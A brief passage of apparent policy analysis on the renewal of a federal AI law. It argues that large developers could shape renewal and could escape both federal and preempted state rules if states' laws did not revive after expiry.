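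Renewal would give the largest developers another chance to influence the law, and they would have the most money to spend on it. Congress would also have to decide whether any state laws it had overridden would take effect again when the federal law expired. If they would not, the largest developers could escape both the federal and state laws by blocking renewal.
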